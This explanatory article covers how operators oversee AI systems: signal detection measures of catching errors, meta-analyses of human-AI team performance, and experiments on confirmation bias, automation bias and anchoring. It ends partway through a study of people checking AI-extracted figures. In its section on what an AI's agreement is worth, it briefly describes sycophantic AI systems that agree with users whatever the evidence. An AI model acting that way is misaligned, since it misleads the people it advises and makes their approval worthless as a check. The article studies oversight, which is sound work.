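# Confirmation bias, vigilance decrement and cultural alignment in human-AI team decisions

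## How people and AI systems decide together, and how their errors are counted

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and an AI system that contribute to the same decision. A radiologist who reads a scan that software has marked up belongs to such a team, and so does a driver who lets the car steer. The operator is the person who decides with the system's help or monitors its work. Operators are there largely to catch the system's errors. They can override the system, which means rejecting or correcting its recommendation, but they often miss the error. They may favour what they already believed, lose attention over a long watch, or find the system's assumptions so familiar that a wrong answer looks right. Such problems are older than current AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research on similar difficulties with automation in aviation,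 nuclear power and industrial production.

### Three ways to share a decision

In the most studied arrangement, the AI recommends and a person decides. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician then reads the images and makes the diagnosis. The clinician could form an opinion before looking at the recommendation, unless the highlights are already on the screen.

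In some teams, the AI acts and a person monitors it. For example, a car may keep its lane and its distance on the motorway while the driver watches the road. If the driver does nothing, the car carries on, even when it is making an error. For most of the journey the driver has no decision to make, but when one is needed, there may be only a second or two to make it.

In another arrangement, the AI asks a person to approve certain actions. For example, an office assistant program drafts a reply to a customer and waits for someone to press "send". This is safer than monitoring in one respect, because no email goes out unless someone sends it. But the operator also sees less, because the program shows them only the actions for which it requests approval, described in its own words.

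Real workplaces mix these arrangements. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient from a system designer who watches results over many cases for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy after deployment) and retrains the system. The two catch different errors, since a small systematic error across a thousand scans may not be noticeable in any single scan.

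### The case for having a person there

One argument is that people have information the system lacks. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that people understand context, have practical know-how that nobody has written down, and can weigh competing values and answer for the result. They describe AI systems as strong at consistent, systematic checking, but say these systems can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a clinician may know that the patient fell down the stairs an hour ago, while the scan-reading software may have only the scan.

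If this is right, people should help most on cases unlike those the system was trained on. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, describes work from 2021 in which Liu and colleagues gave human-AI teams such cases in three challenging tasks, and the teams did no better than the AI alone. The result is not conclusive, since it covers only three tasks and the systems of 2021, but it is a reason not to assume that human knowledge will help.

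The other argument concerns independent errors. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on something the first did not have. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and an operator who checks its work misses 16% of its errors. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the system's errors, an error gets through in 0.8% of cases (5% × 16%). But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a person and a machine may make the same mistakes, since they have often learned from the same publications and data and share the same assumptions. If half of the system's errors repeat a mistake the operator also learned at university, and the operator catches none of those and misses 16% of the rest, errors get through in 2.9% of cases, more than three times as many.

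EU legislators have accepted the case for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A legal duty does not guarantee that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

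### Hits, misses and false alarms

Measuring how well an operator catches an AI system's errors requires counting four outcomes. Each output is either right or wrong, and the operator either flags it as wrong or accepts it. A hit is a wrong output that the operator flags, and a miss is a wrong output that the operator accepts. A false alarm is a right output that the operator flags, and a correct acceptance is a right output that the operator accepts. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so an operator who always relied on it appropriately would produce only hits and correct acceptances.

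The number of hits is a poor measure of performance by itself, because an operator who flags every output catches every error but doesn't help identify which outputs are wrong. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, therefore separates how well an operator can tell wrong outputs from right ones from how readily the operator flags outputs in general.

The theory starts from the idea that each output leaves the operator with some degree of suspicion, which we can place on a scale. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap: some errors look fine and some good answers look odd. In the simplest version the suspicion that wrong outputs arouse follows a bell curve, the suspicion that right outputs arouse follows another of the same width, and the operator flags whatever exceeds a fixed threshold. Two formulas follow:

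hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs flagged. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well the operator tells wrong outputs from right ones. It is the distance between the peaks of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the operator is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much suspicion the operator needs before flagging an output. It is zero midway between the two peaks, and a higher value means fewer flags. Φ(x) (Φ is the Greek capital phi) is the share of a standard bell curve, with its peak at zero and a standard deviation of one, that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

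The curve for wrong outputs peaks at d′/2, and a hit occurs when the suspicion is above c. The peak is d′/2 − c above this threshold, and because a bell curve is symmetrical, the share of the curve above the threshold is Φ(d′/2 − c). The curve for right outputs peaks at −d′/2, which gives the second formula.

Researchers calculate d′ and c by counting an operator's hits and false alarms and converting the two rates with the inverse of Φ, usually written z. This gives d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. An operator with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0.

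If that operator reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, the hit rate of Φ(1), or 84.1%, means the operator catches about 42 errors and misses 8. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, so the operator also flags about 151 of the 950 correct outputs. Just over one in five of the 193 flags marks a real error. The table compares this case with three variations.

| 1,000 outputs checked | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct acceptances |
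|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 0, 50 wrong | 42 | 8 | 151 | 799 |
| d′ = 2, c = 1.5, 50 wrong | 15 | 35 | 6 | 944 |
| d′ = 1, c = 0, 50 wrong | 35 | 15 | 293 | 657 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0, 5 wrong | 4 | 1 | 158 | 837 |

When c rises to 1.5, the operator can tell errors from correct output as well as before but is less willing to flag cases, and hits fall from 42 to 15. A drop in hits alone therefore doesn't show that the operator has become worse at spotting errors. When d′ drops to 1, the operator does become worse, and hits fall while false alarms nearly double. The last row lowers the prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error, from 5% to 0.5%, as would happen if the AI system improved. The operator's skill and threshold are the same, but only about one flag in 40 is now a real error.

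If a flag only sends the output for a second look, each false alarm takes a few minutes. But if the decision has only two options and the operator reverses every output that looks wrong, each false alarm turns a right decision into a wrong one. The AI alone would make 50 wrong decisions in 1,000. With the operator at c = 0, the team makes 159, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 84%, even though the operator catches most of the AI's errors. With the same operator at c = 1.5, the team makes roughly 40, slightly fewer than the AI alone.

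Even so, the higher threshold is not necessarily the right one. Compared with no check at all, the operator at c = 0 prevents 42 errors but raises 151 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 3.6 times the harm of a false alarm. That may well be true for bleeding in the brain, but it probably isn't for spam. The model is also a simplification, since a real operator's sensitivity and threshold may change from one hour, or one kind of case, to the next.

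### What happens on average

The worked example suggests that a team with a competent checker can do worse than the machine alone. Experiments have found this often enough for it to show up in the average. The reference point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes. Each paper had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

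Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples, so the combinations scored roughly two thirds of a standard deviation higher. However, they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on people alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both the person and the AI "synergy", so on average they found augmentation but not synergy.

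When people alone outperformed the AI, the team did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection found both results by changing only the task, while keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, barely above chance, while the AI again scored 73% and the two together 69%.

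Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own view over the machine's. In the terms used above, they have a higher d′ for the AI's errors. This is a hypothesis, and the bird and review tasks differ in more than people's skill at them. But it is consistent with the base rates. When the AI is right most of the time, most of the outputs an operator could overrule are correct, so the operator must be good at spotting errors to avoid making the decisions worse.

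Team performance also varied by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, teams performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero. Explaining the AI's output and displaying its confidence, two popular remedies at the time, made no significant difference to team performance.

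The overall loss in the meta-analysis predicts little about any particular workplace, because it is an average over experiments that varied enormously. It is also measured against a strict benchmark, the better performer as identified after the results are in, and an employer who must choose in advance cannot always identify that performer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the finding applies to the radiologist with the marked-up scan but has little bearing on the driver watching the car or the clerk approving emails. According to *Confirmation bias*, the studies from 2022 and 2023 on their own show neither an overall loss nor a gain.

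Later work has partly qualified and partly repeated the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the same 74 papers and argues that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Many never told participants whether their decisions were correct. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy. The paper rightly calls this finding tentative, because studies with feedback may differ from the others in many other ways.

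Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published the largest update to their earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. When the team left out eight outliers among those 54 experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. Teams in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task did better on both comparisons, but no controlled experiment has yet confirmed this association.

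The update is a preprint by the same three researchers and uses the same statistical model, so it is not an independent replication. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use. Still, both effects had the same signs as before, even though almost all the studies were new and covered a different kind of AI.

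Medicine seems to follow the same pattern. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human-AI teams in healthcare, which found that AI often improves clinicians' performance but that strong complementarity is rare. For now, the safest conclusion from all this work is that AI usually helps the person, but we can't assume that the person improves on what a stronger AI would do alone.

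Confirmation bias, the vigilance decrement and cultural alignment can help explain why an operator accepted a wrong output or rejected a right one, which averages do not. Confirmation bias means that people seek, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, so they can miss an AI error that agrees with them. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task, so an operator may miss an error late in a shift that they would have caught at the start. Cultural alignment is the degree to which an AI system's values, assumptions and manner match those of the people who work with it. A poor match can lead them to dismiss good advice, and too comfortable a match can lead them to accept bad advice.

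## What confirmation bias is, and when agreeing with an AI is reasonable

An operator who accepts an AI's answer because it fits what they already believed may be biased, or may have two good reasons to believe it. To tell these apart, we need a more precise definition of confirmation bias and a way to calculate how much an AI's agreement should raise our confidence.

In a 1998 review that shares the title *Confirmation bias* with the 2025 paper on AI oversight, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson used the term for one-sidedness that people don't notice in themselves. For example, a doctor who asks only about the symptoms of the illness she suspects may think she is examining the patient fairly. A defence lawyer who gathers only evidence of innocence doesn't fit the definition, because she knows she is being one-sided and it is her job. Nickerson found the bias both in people defending beliefs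 they cared about and in people with no personal stake, such as those testing a guess about a puzzle.

### Search, weighing and memory

Biased search affects what people look at. A doctor who suspects migraine may ask about nausea but not about a recent fall.

In biased weighing, people see evidence for both sides but judge it by how well it fits their expectations. Nickerson describes a 1983 experiment in which Darley and Gross showed two groups the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off family judged her work to be above her grade level, while the group that believed she was from a poor family judged it to be below.

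Memory can also be biased. Nickerson describes a 1989 study by Kuhn in which children and young adults tended to remember evidence as fitting their theory better than it had. Some misremembered the evidence and others misremembered the theory. Bias in memory is harder to study than bias in searching for or weighing evidence, because people who recall more reasons for their own side may have forgotten opposing ones, or may hold their view because they know more reasons for it. In one study, participants could give reasons against their own view when researchers asked for them, which is the idea behind a remedy called considering the opposite.

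Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, observed biased weighing and biased search separately. When participants read arguments on both sides of gun control or affirmative action, they argued against the ones they disliked and accepted the rest uncritically. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they sought out their own side. The two biases can need different remedies when a person checks an AI's work. A prompt to look at the image that shows the bleeding may be enough for a radiologist who never scrolled to it, but it won't help one who saw the bleeding and dismissed it as a flaw in the image.

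### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In the classic experiment on search, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to find it. Students wrote down other sets of three numbers, one at a time, with their reason for choosing each, and Wason said whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to try as few sets as possible and to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so and the student continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

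The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Students typically started with a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18. Each set got a yes, because numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order. To discover the mistake, a student had to try a set that their own rule excluded, such as 1, 4, 9, and learn that it also got a yes.

Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, while those who announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The successful students had also tried far more sets that conflicted with their earlier ideas. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right the next time. Nine students announced two or more wrong rules. One of them proposed that each number was two more than the last, then that the middle number was the average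 of the other two, then that the gaps were equal, and then that the same number was added each time. Her last three rules were nearly the same in different words. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs. Nickerson reports that Wetherick objected in 1962 that the numbers a student tries don't, alone, show what the student is trying to do. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "numbers that go up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". Wason answered with further analyses and experiments, in which some students understood how to rule out an idea but many did not.

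Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, described what the students did as a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where one expects a yes. In Wason's task this can't reveal the error, because every set that fits the student's rule also fits the true one. But if the true rule were narrower than the student's, say "consecutive even numbers" when the student believes "numbers that go up by two", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would get a no and refute the student's rule, while sets that don't go up by two could never refute it.

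Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether their hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are still the better bet for refuting it when the thing they want to predict is uncommon and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. For example, suppose a radiologist believes that an AI misreads blurry scans and no others. Of 1,000 scans, 50 are blurry and the AI misreads 50, but only 20 are both. If she checks a blurry scan, there is a 60% chance (30 in 50) that the AI read it correctly, which refutes her belief. If she checks a sharp scan, there is only a 3.2% chance (30 in 950) that the AI misread it. The positive test is 19 times as likely to show that she is wrong. In general, if the hypothesis and the real phenomenon each cover a share p of all cases, and neither fits the other perfectly, then:

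chance that a positive test refutes ÷ chance that a negative test refutes = (1 − p) / p

The ratio is above 1 whenever p is below one half. So looking where we expect to find something isn't necessarily a sign of bias, and it can be the quickest way to learn that we are wrong.

However, checking the blurry scans can only show the radiologist where she was too suspicious. The 30 errors she didn't expect are all in the sharp scans, and these are the most likely to reach a patient. Klayman and Ha make the same point about serious infectious diseases, where missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative. An operator who checks only where she expects errors may oversee the AI badly, even if she tests her hypothesis efficiently.

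### Mixed evidence and opposite views

Wason's students had little reason to care about their rules. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 undergraduates who cared about capital punishment, some in favour of it and some against. Everyone read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side considered the study that supported its view more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides reported being more convinced of their original view.

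Later work supports the finding of biased ratings more firmly than the finding of growing disagreement. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that mixed evidence only infrequently makes moderate views more extreme. The original design also lacked a comparison group that read only one side, since everyone read one study on each side.

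Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, filled this gap by randomly assigning people to read different combinations of studies. Among people with moderate views, each study in favour of deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by 0.24. Among the 183 people with extreme views, a study against deterrence lowered belief by 0.31, while a study in favour had no statistically clear effect. They found no evidence that contrary information strengthens people's existing views in any of their three experiments, which covered gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. A later list of corrections, *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, does not change that conclusion.

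This is encouraging for oversight because an operator who sees contrary evidence will probably adjust their judgment in the right direction, though they may not adjust it enough.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true divided by the probability if it is false. Nickerson reports that people often consider only the first of these probabilities, asking whether the evidence fits their belief but not whether it would fit the alternative equally well.

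Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure that a scan shows no bleeding, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then notices a faint bright patch that is four times as likely to appear if there is bleeding as if there isn't. This should lower the odds to 1 to 1, making her 50% sure. If she gives the patch too little weight and divides the odds by 2, the square root of 4, they fall only to 2 to 1 and she remains 67% sure.

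Her confidence that there is no bleeding fell from 80% to 67%, less than half as far as it should have, though a colleague who saw it fall might think her open-minded. The shortfall grows with more evidence. After a second, independent sign of the same strength, she should be only 20% sure that there is no bleeding, but she is still 50% sure.

### What an AI's agreement is worth

The same rule applies when the evidence is an AI's answer. Suppose the radiologist is 80% sure there is no bleeding, and the AI agrees. The AI is right 75% of the time, whether or not there is bleeding, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. It is three times as likely to answer "no bleeding" if she is right as if she is wrong (75% against 25%), so the odds that she is right rise from 4:1 to 12:1. She should now be 92% sure, and this increase in confidence is not a sign of bias.

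If the AI disagrees, the odds fall to 4 to 3 and she should be 57% sure. She should still favour her own answer, though with much less confidence, so rejecting the AI's answer isn't enough to show confirmation bias either.

An AI that merely echoes her would agree whether she was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 80%. Sycophantic AI systems, which tend to agree with their users whatever the evidence, fall between this case and an AI that always answers independently. If the AI echoes her half the time and otherwise gives its own answer with 75% accuracy, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 85%. Its disagreement should lower her confidence as much as that of an equally accurate independent AI, because it disagrees only when it gives its own answer.

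Often an operator doesn't know how good the AI is. Suppose the radiologist thinks it equally likely that the AI is right 90% of the time or that it is no better than a coin toss. If it disagrees with her, her confidence in her own answer should fall from 80% to 63%, and her confidence that the AI is right 90% of the time should fall from 50% to 34%. It is reasonable to think less of a source that contradicts what we have good grounds to believe, so the participants who rated the unwelcome study less highly were not necessarily biased. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) goes further and argues that even growing disagreement is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias.

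The radiologist would be wrong to count the disagreement twice. If she first lowers her rating of the AI because it contradicted her and then uses that lower rating to discount the same answer, she ends up at about 70% instead of 63%.

### Telling confirmation bias from automation bias and anchoring

An operator can accept a wrong answer for reasons other than confirmation bias. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, regardless of what the operator already believed. Anchoring means that the first value or answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. To tell the three apart, we need cases that vary both in whether the AI's answer matches the operator's belief and in whether that answer is correct.

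Suppose the radiologist's initial belief is right for 80% of scans and the AI is right for 75%, independently of each other. The table shows how 1,000 scans would divide and what an operator with a strong form of each bias would do.

| The AI's answer | Scans | Confirmation bias | Automation bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her, right | 600 | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
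| Agrees with her, wrong | 50 | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Disagrees with her, right | 150 | Rejects it, a mistake | Accepts it | Keeps the answer she saw first |
| Disagrees with her, wrong | 200 | Rejects it | Accepts it, a mistake | Keeps the answer she saw first |

When the AI agrees with her, all three biases lead her to accept its answer, so the 50 shared errors can't show which bias is at work. The disagreements can, because confirmation bias makes her reject right answers while automation bias makes her accept wrong ones. Each bias also makes her look good in the other row. An operator who never changes her mind rejects all 200 of the AI's wrong answers when they disagree, which could look like excellent oversight unless someone also counted the 150 right answers she rejected.

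An unbiased operator who is 80% sure should usually keep her answer when this AI disagrees, so even disagreements need a comparison to reveal bias. One test is to change the AI's accuracy and tell her the new figure. If it rises to 95%, the chance that she is right after a disagreement falls to 17%, and someone who keeps rejecting its answers is either favouring her own belief or distrusting machines in general. Her confidence after the AI agrees with her can show which, because confirmation bias would raise it above what the AI's accuracy justifies, while general distrust would keep it below that level. To detect automation bias, the researcher would lower the accuracy to 60% and see whether she still accepts the AI's answers over her own.

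Changing whether the radiologist or the AI answers first helps distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias and automation bias. Suppose she believes from long experience that patients who walk in and talk normally rarely have bleeding. For half the scans she records her reading before she sees the AI's answer, and for the rest she sees the AI's answer first. In both orders, confirmation bias pulls her towards her belief and automation bias pulls her towards the AI's answer, but anchoring pulls her towards whichever answer came first.

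Changing when the operator sees the AI's answer won't necessarily solve the problem. De Brito Duarte and Campos, in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that an answer shown first can become an anchor, while a delayed one may only reinforce an opinion the operator has already formed. The biases can also combine. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, note that people may rely too much on systems that reinforce their beliefs and too little on systems that could correct them.

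### Is it a bias to defer to a more accurate AI?

If an AI is better at a task than the operator, it seems odd to blame the operator for following it. The argument has three premises:

1. On cases of this kind, the AI is right more often than the operator.
2. When the two disagree, the operator has no further information about which of them is right.
3. The aim is to make as few wrong decisions as possible, and every wrong decision counts the same.

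It follows that the operator should accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree, and that doing so is no bias.

Suppose an AI reads 95% of scans correctly and a radiologist 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 scans they disagree on 230, and the AI is right about 190 of these. The radiologist makes 50 wrong decisions if she always defers to the AI and 200 if she always follows her own view. By deferring, she gives the AI's output the weight its reliability warrants, which is the opposite of automation bias. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI performs better than the human alone.

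However, each premise can be false. An accuracy of 95% is an average, and the AI may do much worse on some scans. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have metal implants and the AI reads only 30 of their scans correctly. Its overall accuracy can still be 95%, but a radiologist who reads 80% of such scans correctly shouldn't defer to the AI when a patient has a metal implant. Some mistakes may also do more harm than others. If a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm, the radiologist may be right to act on her suspicion of bleeding even when the AI is more likely to be correct.

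The second premise fails if the operator can find out more, and oversight depends on her being able to. A radiologist who always defers to the AI catches none of its 50 errors, and the hospital would get the same decisions without her. She is there to catch those errors, and she can't identify them from the AI's average accuracy, however high it is.

Her own opinion can help with that, even though it is less accurate than the AI's. When she and the AI agree, the AI is wrong about 10 scans in 770, or 1.3%. When they disagree, it is wrong about 40 in 230, or 17%. She shouldn't overrule it every time they disagree, but these scans most deserve a second look. If a colleague or a further test settled all 230 disagreements correctly, only the 10 shared errors would remain. If she defers to the AI at once, she loses this information about which scans to recheck.

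Sometimes an operator can't tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, and no colleague or test can settle the matter. Deferring is then the best she can do. It would be unfair to call her biased, but her approval should not count as a safeguard.

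## Experiments on confirmation bias in work with AI

An experiment can show that operators favour what they already believed only if it records their belief before they see the AI's answer. Few experiments do this. Most show people an answer and count how often they accept it when it is wrong. This measures overreliance but doesn't isolate confirmation bias, because automation bias and anchoring can also cause overreliance.

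### Pathologists who estimated first

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) first recorded what 28 pathology experts believed without AI help, by asking them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists make such estimates routinely, because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the same experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half the images. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half the images and much less accurate on the rest.

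The first analysis covered wrong final answers where the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure were both too high or both too low. For every extra percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final answer was about 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. This looks like confirmation bias, since experts gave final answers closer to the AI's figure when that figure was closer to their first estimate.

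But Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always gives the AI the same weight could also produce this result. Suppose a pathologist always moves 40% of the way from her own estimate to the AI's. If she first says 50% and the AI says 60%, she ends up at 54%, 6 points from the AI. If the AI says 90%, she ends up at 66%, 24 points from it. In both cases 60% of the original gap remains, because she gives near and distant advice the same weight.

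They therefore estimated the weights separately for near and distant advice. In 78 cases, the AI's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and both were wrong in the same direction. In these cases, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.25. In 139 cases, the AI's figure was further away, and the weights were 0.43 for the AI and 0.47 for the expert. Experts were also more confident after near advice, at 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 after distant advice.

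This is what confirmation bias would produce, but the choice of cases probably exaggerates the effect. Both groups include only final answers that were more than five points off. Suppose 60% of the cells are tumour cells, and an expert first estimates 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and switches to 58%. She has accepted almost all of the advice, though it was far from her first estimate, but the analysis leaves her out because her final answer is within five points. No group estimated the images twice without the AI, so we also don't know how much the answers would have changed anyway. Part of the difference in weights may also be reasonable, like the radiologist's doubts about an AI that contradicted her.

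Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the figure of 0.61 from the first analysis was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, and they concluded that time pressure appeared to weaken the bias. They also measured how far experts moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final answer − first estimate| ÷ (|final answer − AI's figure| + |final answer − first estimate|)

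This measure is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its figure. It rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

The two results may be the same one. An expert who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's figure would produce the 0.65, and one who always moves 44% of the way would produce the 0.56. Neither would be treating advice close to their own estimate differently from distant advice. Since Rosbach and colleagues repeated only their first analysis for time pressure, the safer conclusion is that hurried experts relied more on the AI whatever it answered. They similarly suggest that automation bias may overshadow confirmation bias when time is short.

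In a study by Rosenbacke, medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. This does not show that the physicians were biased, because unbiased physicians would also become more confident when an AI agreed with them.

### Psychologists and civil servants

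In an earlier, simpler experiment, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave psychologists case descriptions and triage recommendations (advice on how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind) from a mock AI. The psychologists trusted a recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their own judgement. Those who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of advice that contradicted them.

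This design can separate confirmation bias from automation bias, but it is worse at separating confirmation bias from sound judgement. A psychologist who is usually right should be hard to persuade, and we can't tell from self-rated expertise who is usually right.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for a related pattern in public administration that they called selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in a general sample of Dutch participants but not among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The study is an indirect test of confirmation bias, because a participant may not believe the stereotype.

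### Labels on pairs of faces

An AI's answer can also influence people who haven't formed a view yet. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers 12 pairs of similar-looking faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

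The table gives the results for the 343 volunteers who passed a check with celebrity photographs. The criterion is how alike two faces must look before a volunteer calls them the same person, so a lower value means more "same" answers.

| Label | Answered "same" when it was the same person | Answered "same" when it was not | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
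| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the criterion but had no clear effect on sensitivity (d′). It seems that volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well as before but needed less similarity to accept a pair labelled "same person". Sensitivity should have fallen if the labels distracted people from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested. If border officers behaved the same way as the volunteers, a false match from the computer would lead them to let through 25 impostors in 100 instead of 19.

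Labels from a computer and from a human had nearly the same effect, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than distrusted a computer's. Anchoring therefore explains this better than a special deference to machines. The labels influenced the volunteers, but the size of that influence may have been reasonable, because the volunteers didn't know that the labels were worthless, and someone who receives a useful second opinion should move their criterion towards it. The experiment also can't isolate confirmation bias, because Howard and colleagues didn't record what the same volunteers thought of a pair before seeing its label.

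### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what affects how well people check an AI's work. Their 2,784 participants, who did short paid tasks online, each saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants decided whether it was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that real language models had made.

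The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who flagged an error also had to type the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

The AI's early accuracy made no meaningful difference. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, though three tables may be too few to change what people already think of AI. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. A larger reward might still work, since this one was small and most people couldn't win it. But participants may already have been doing their best.

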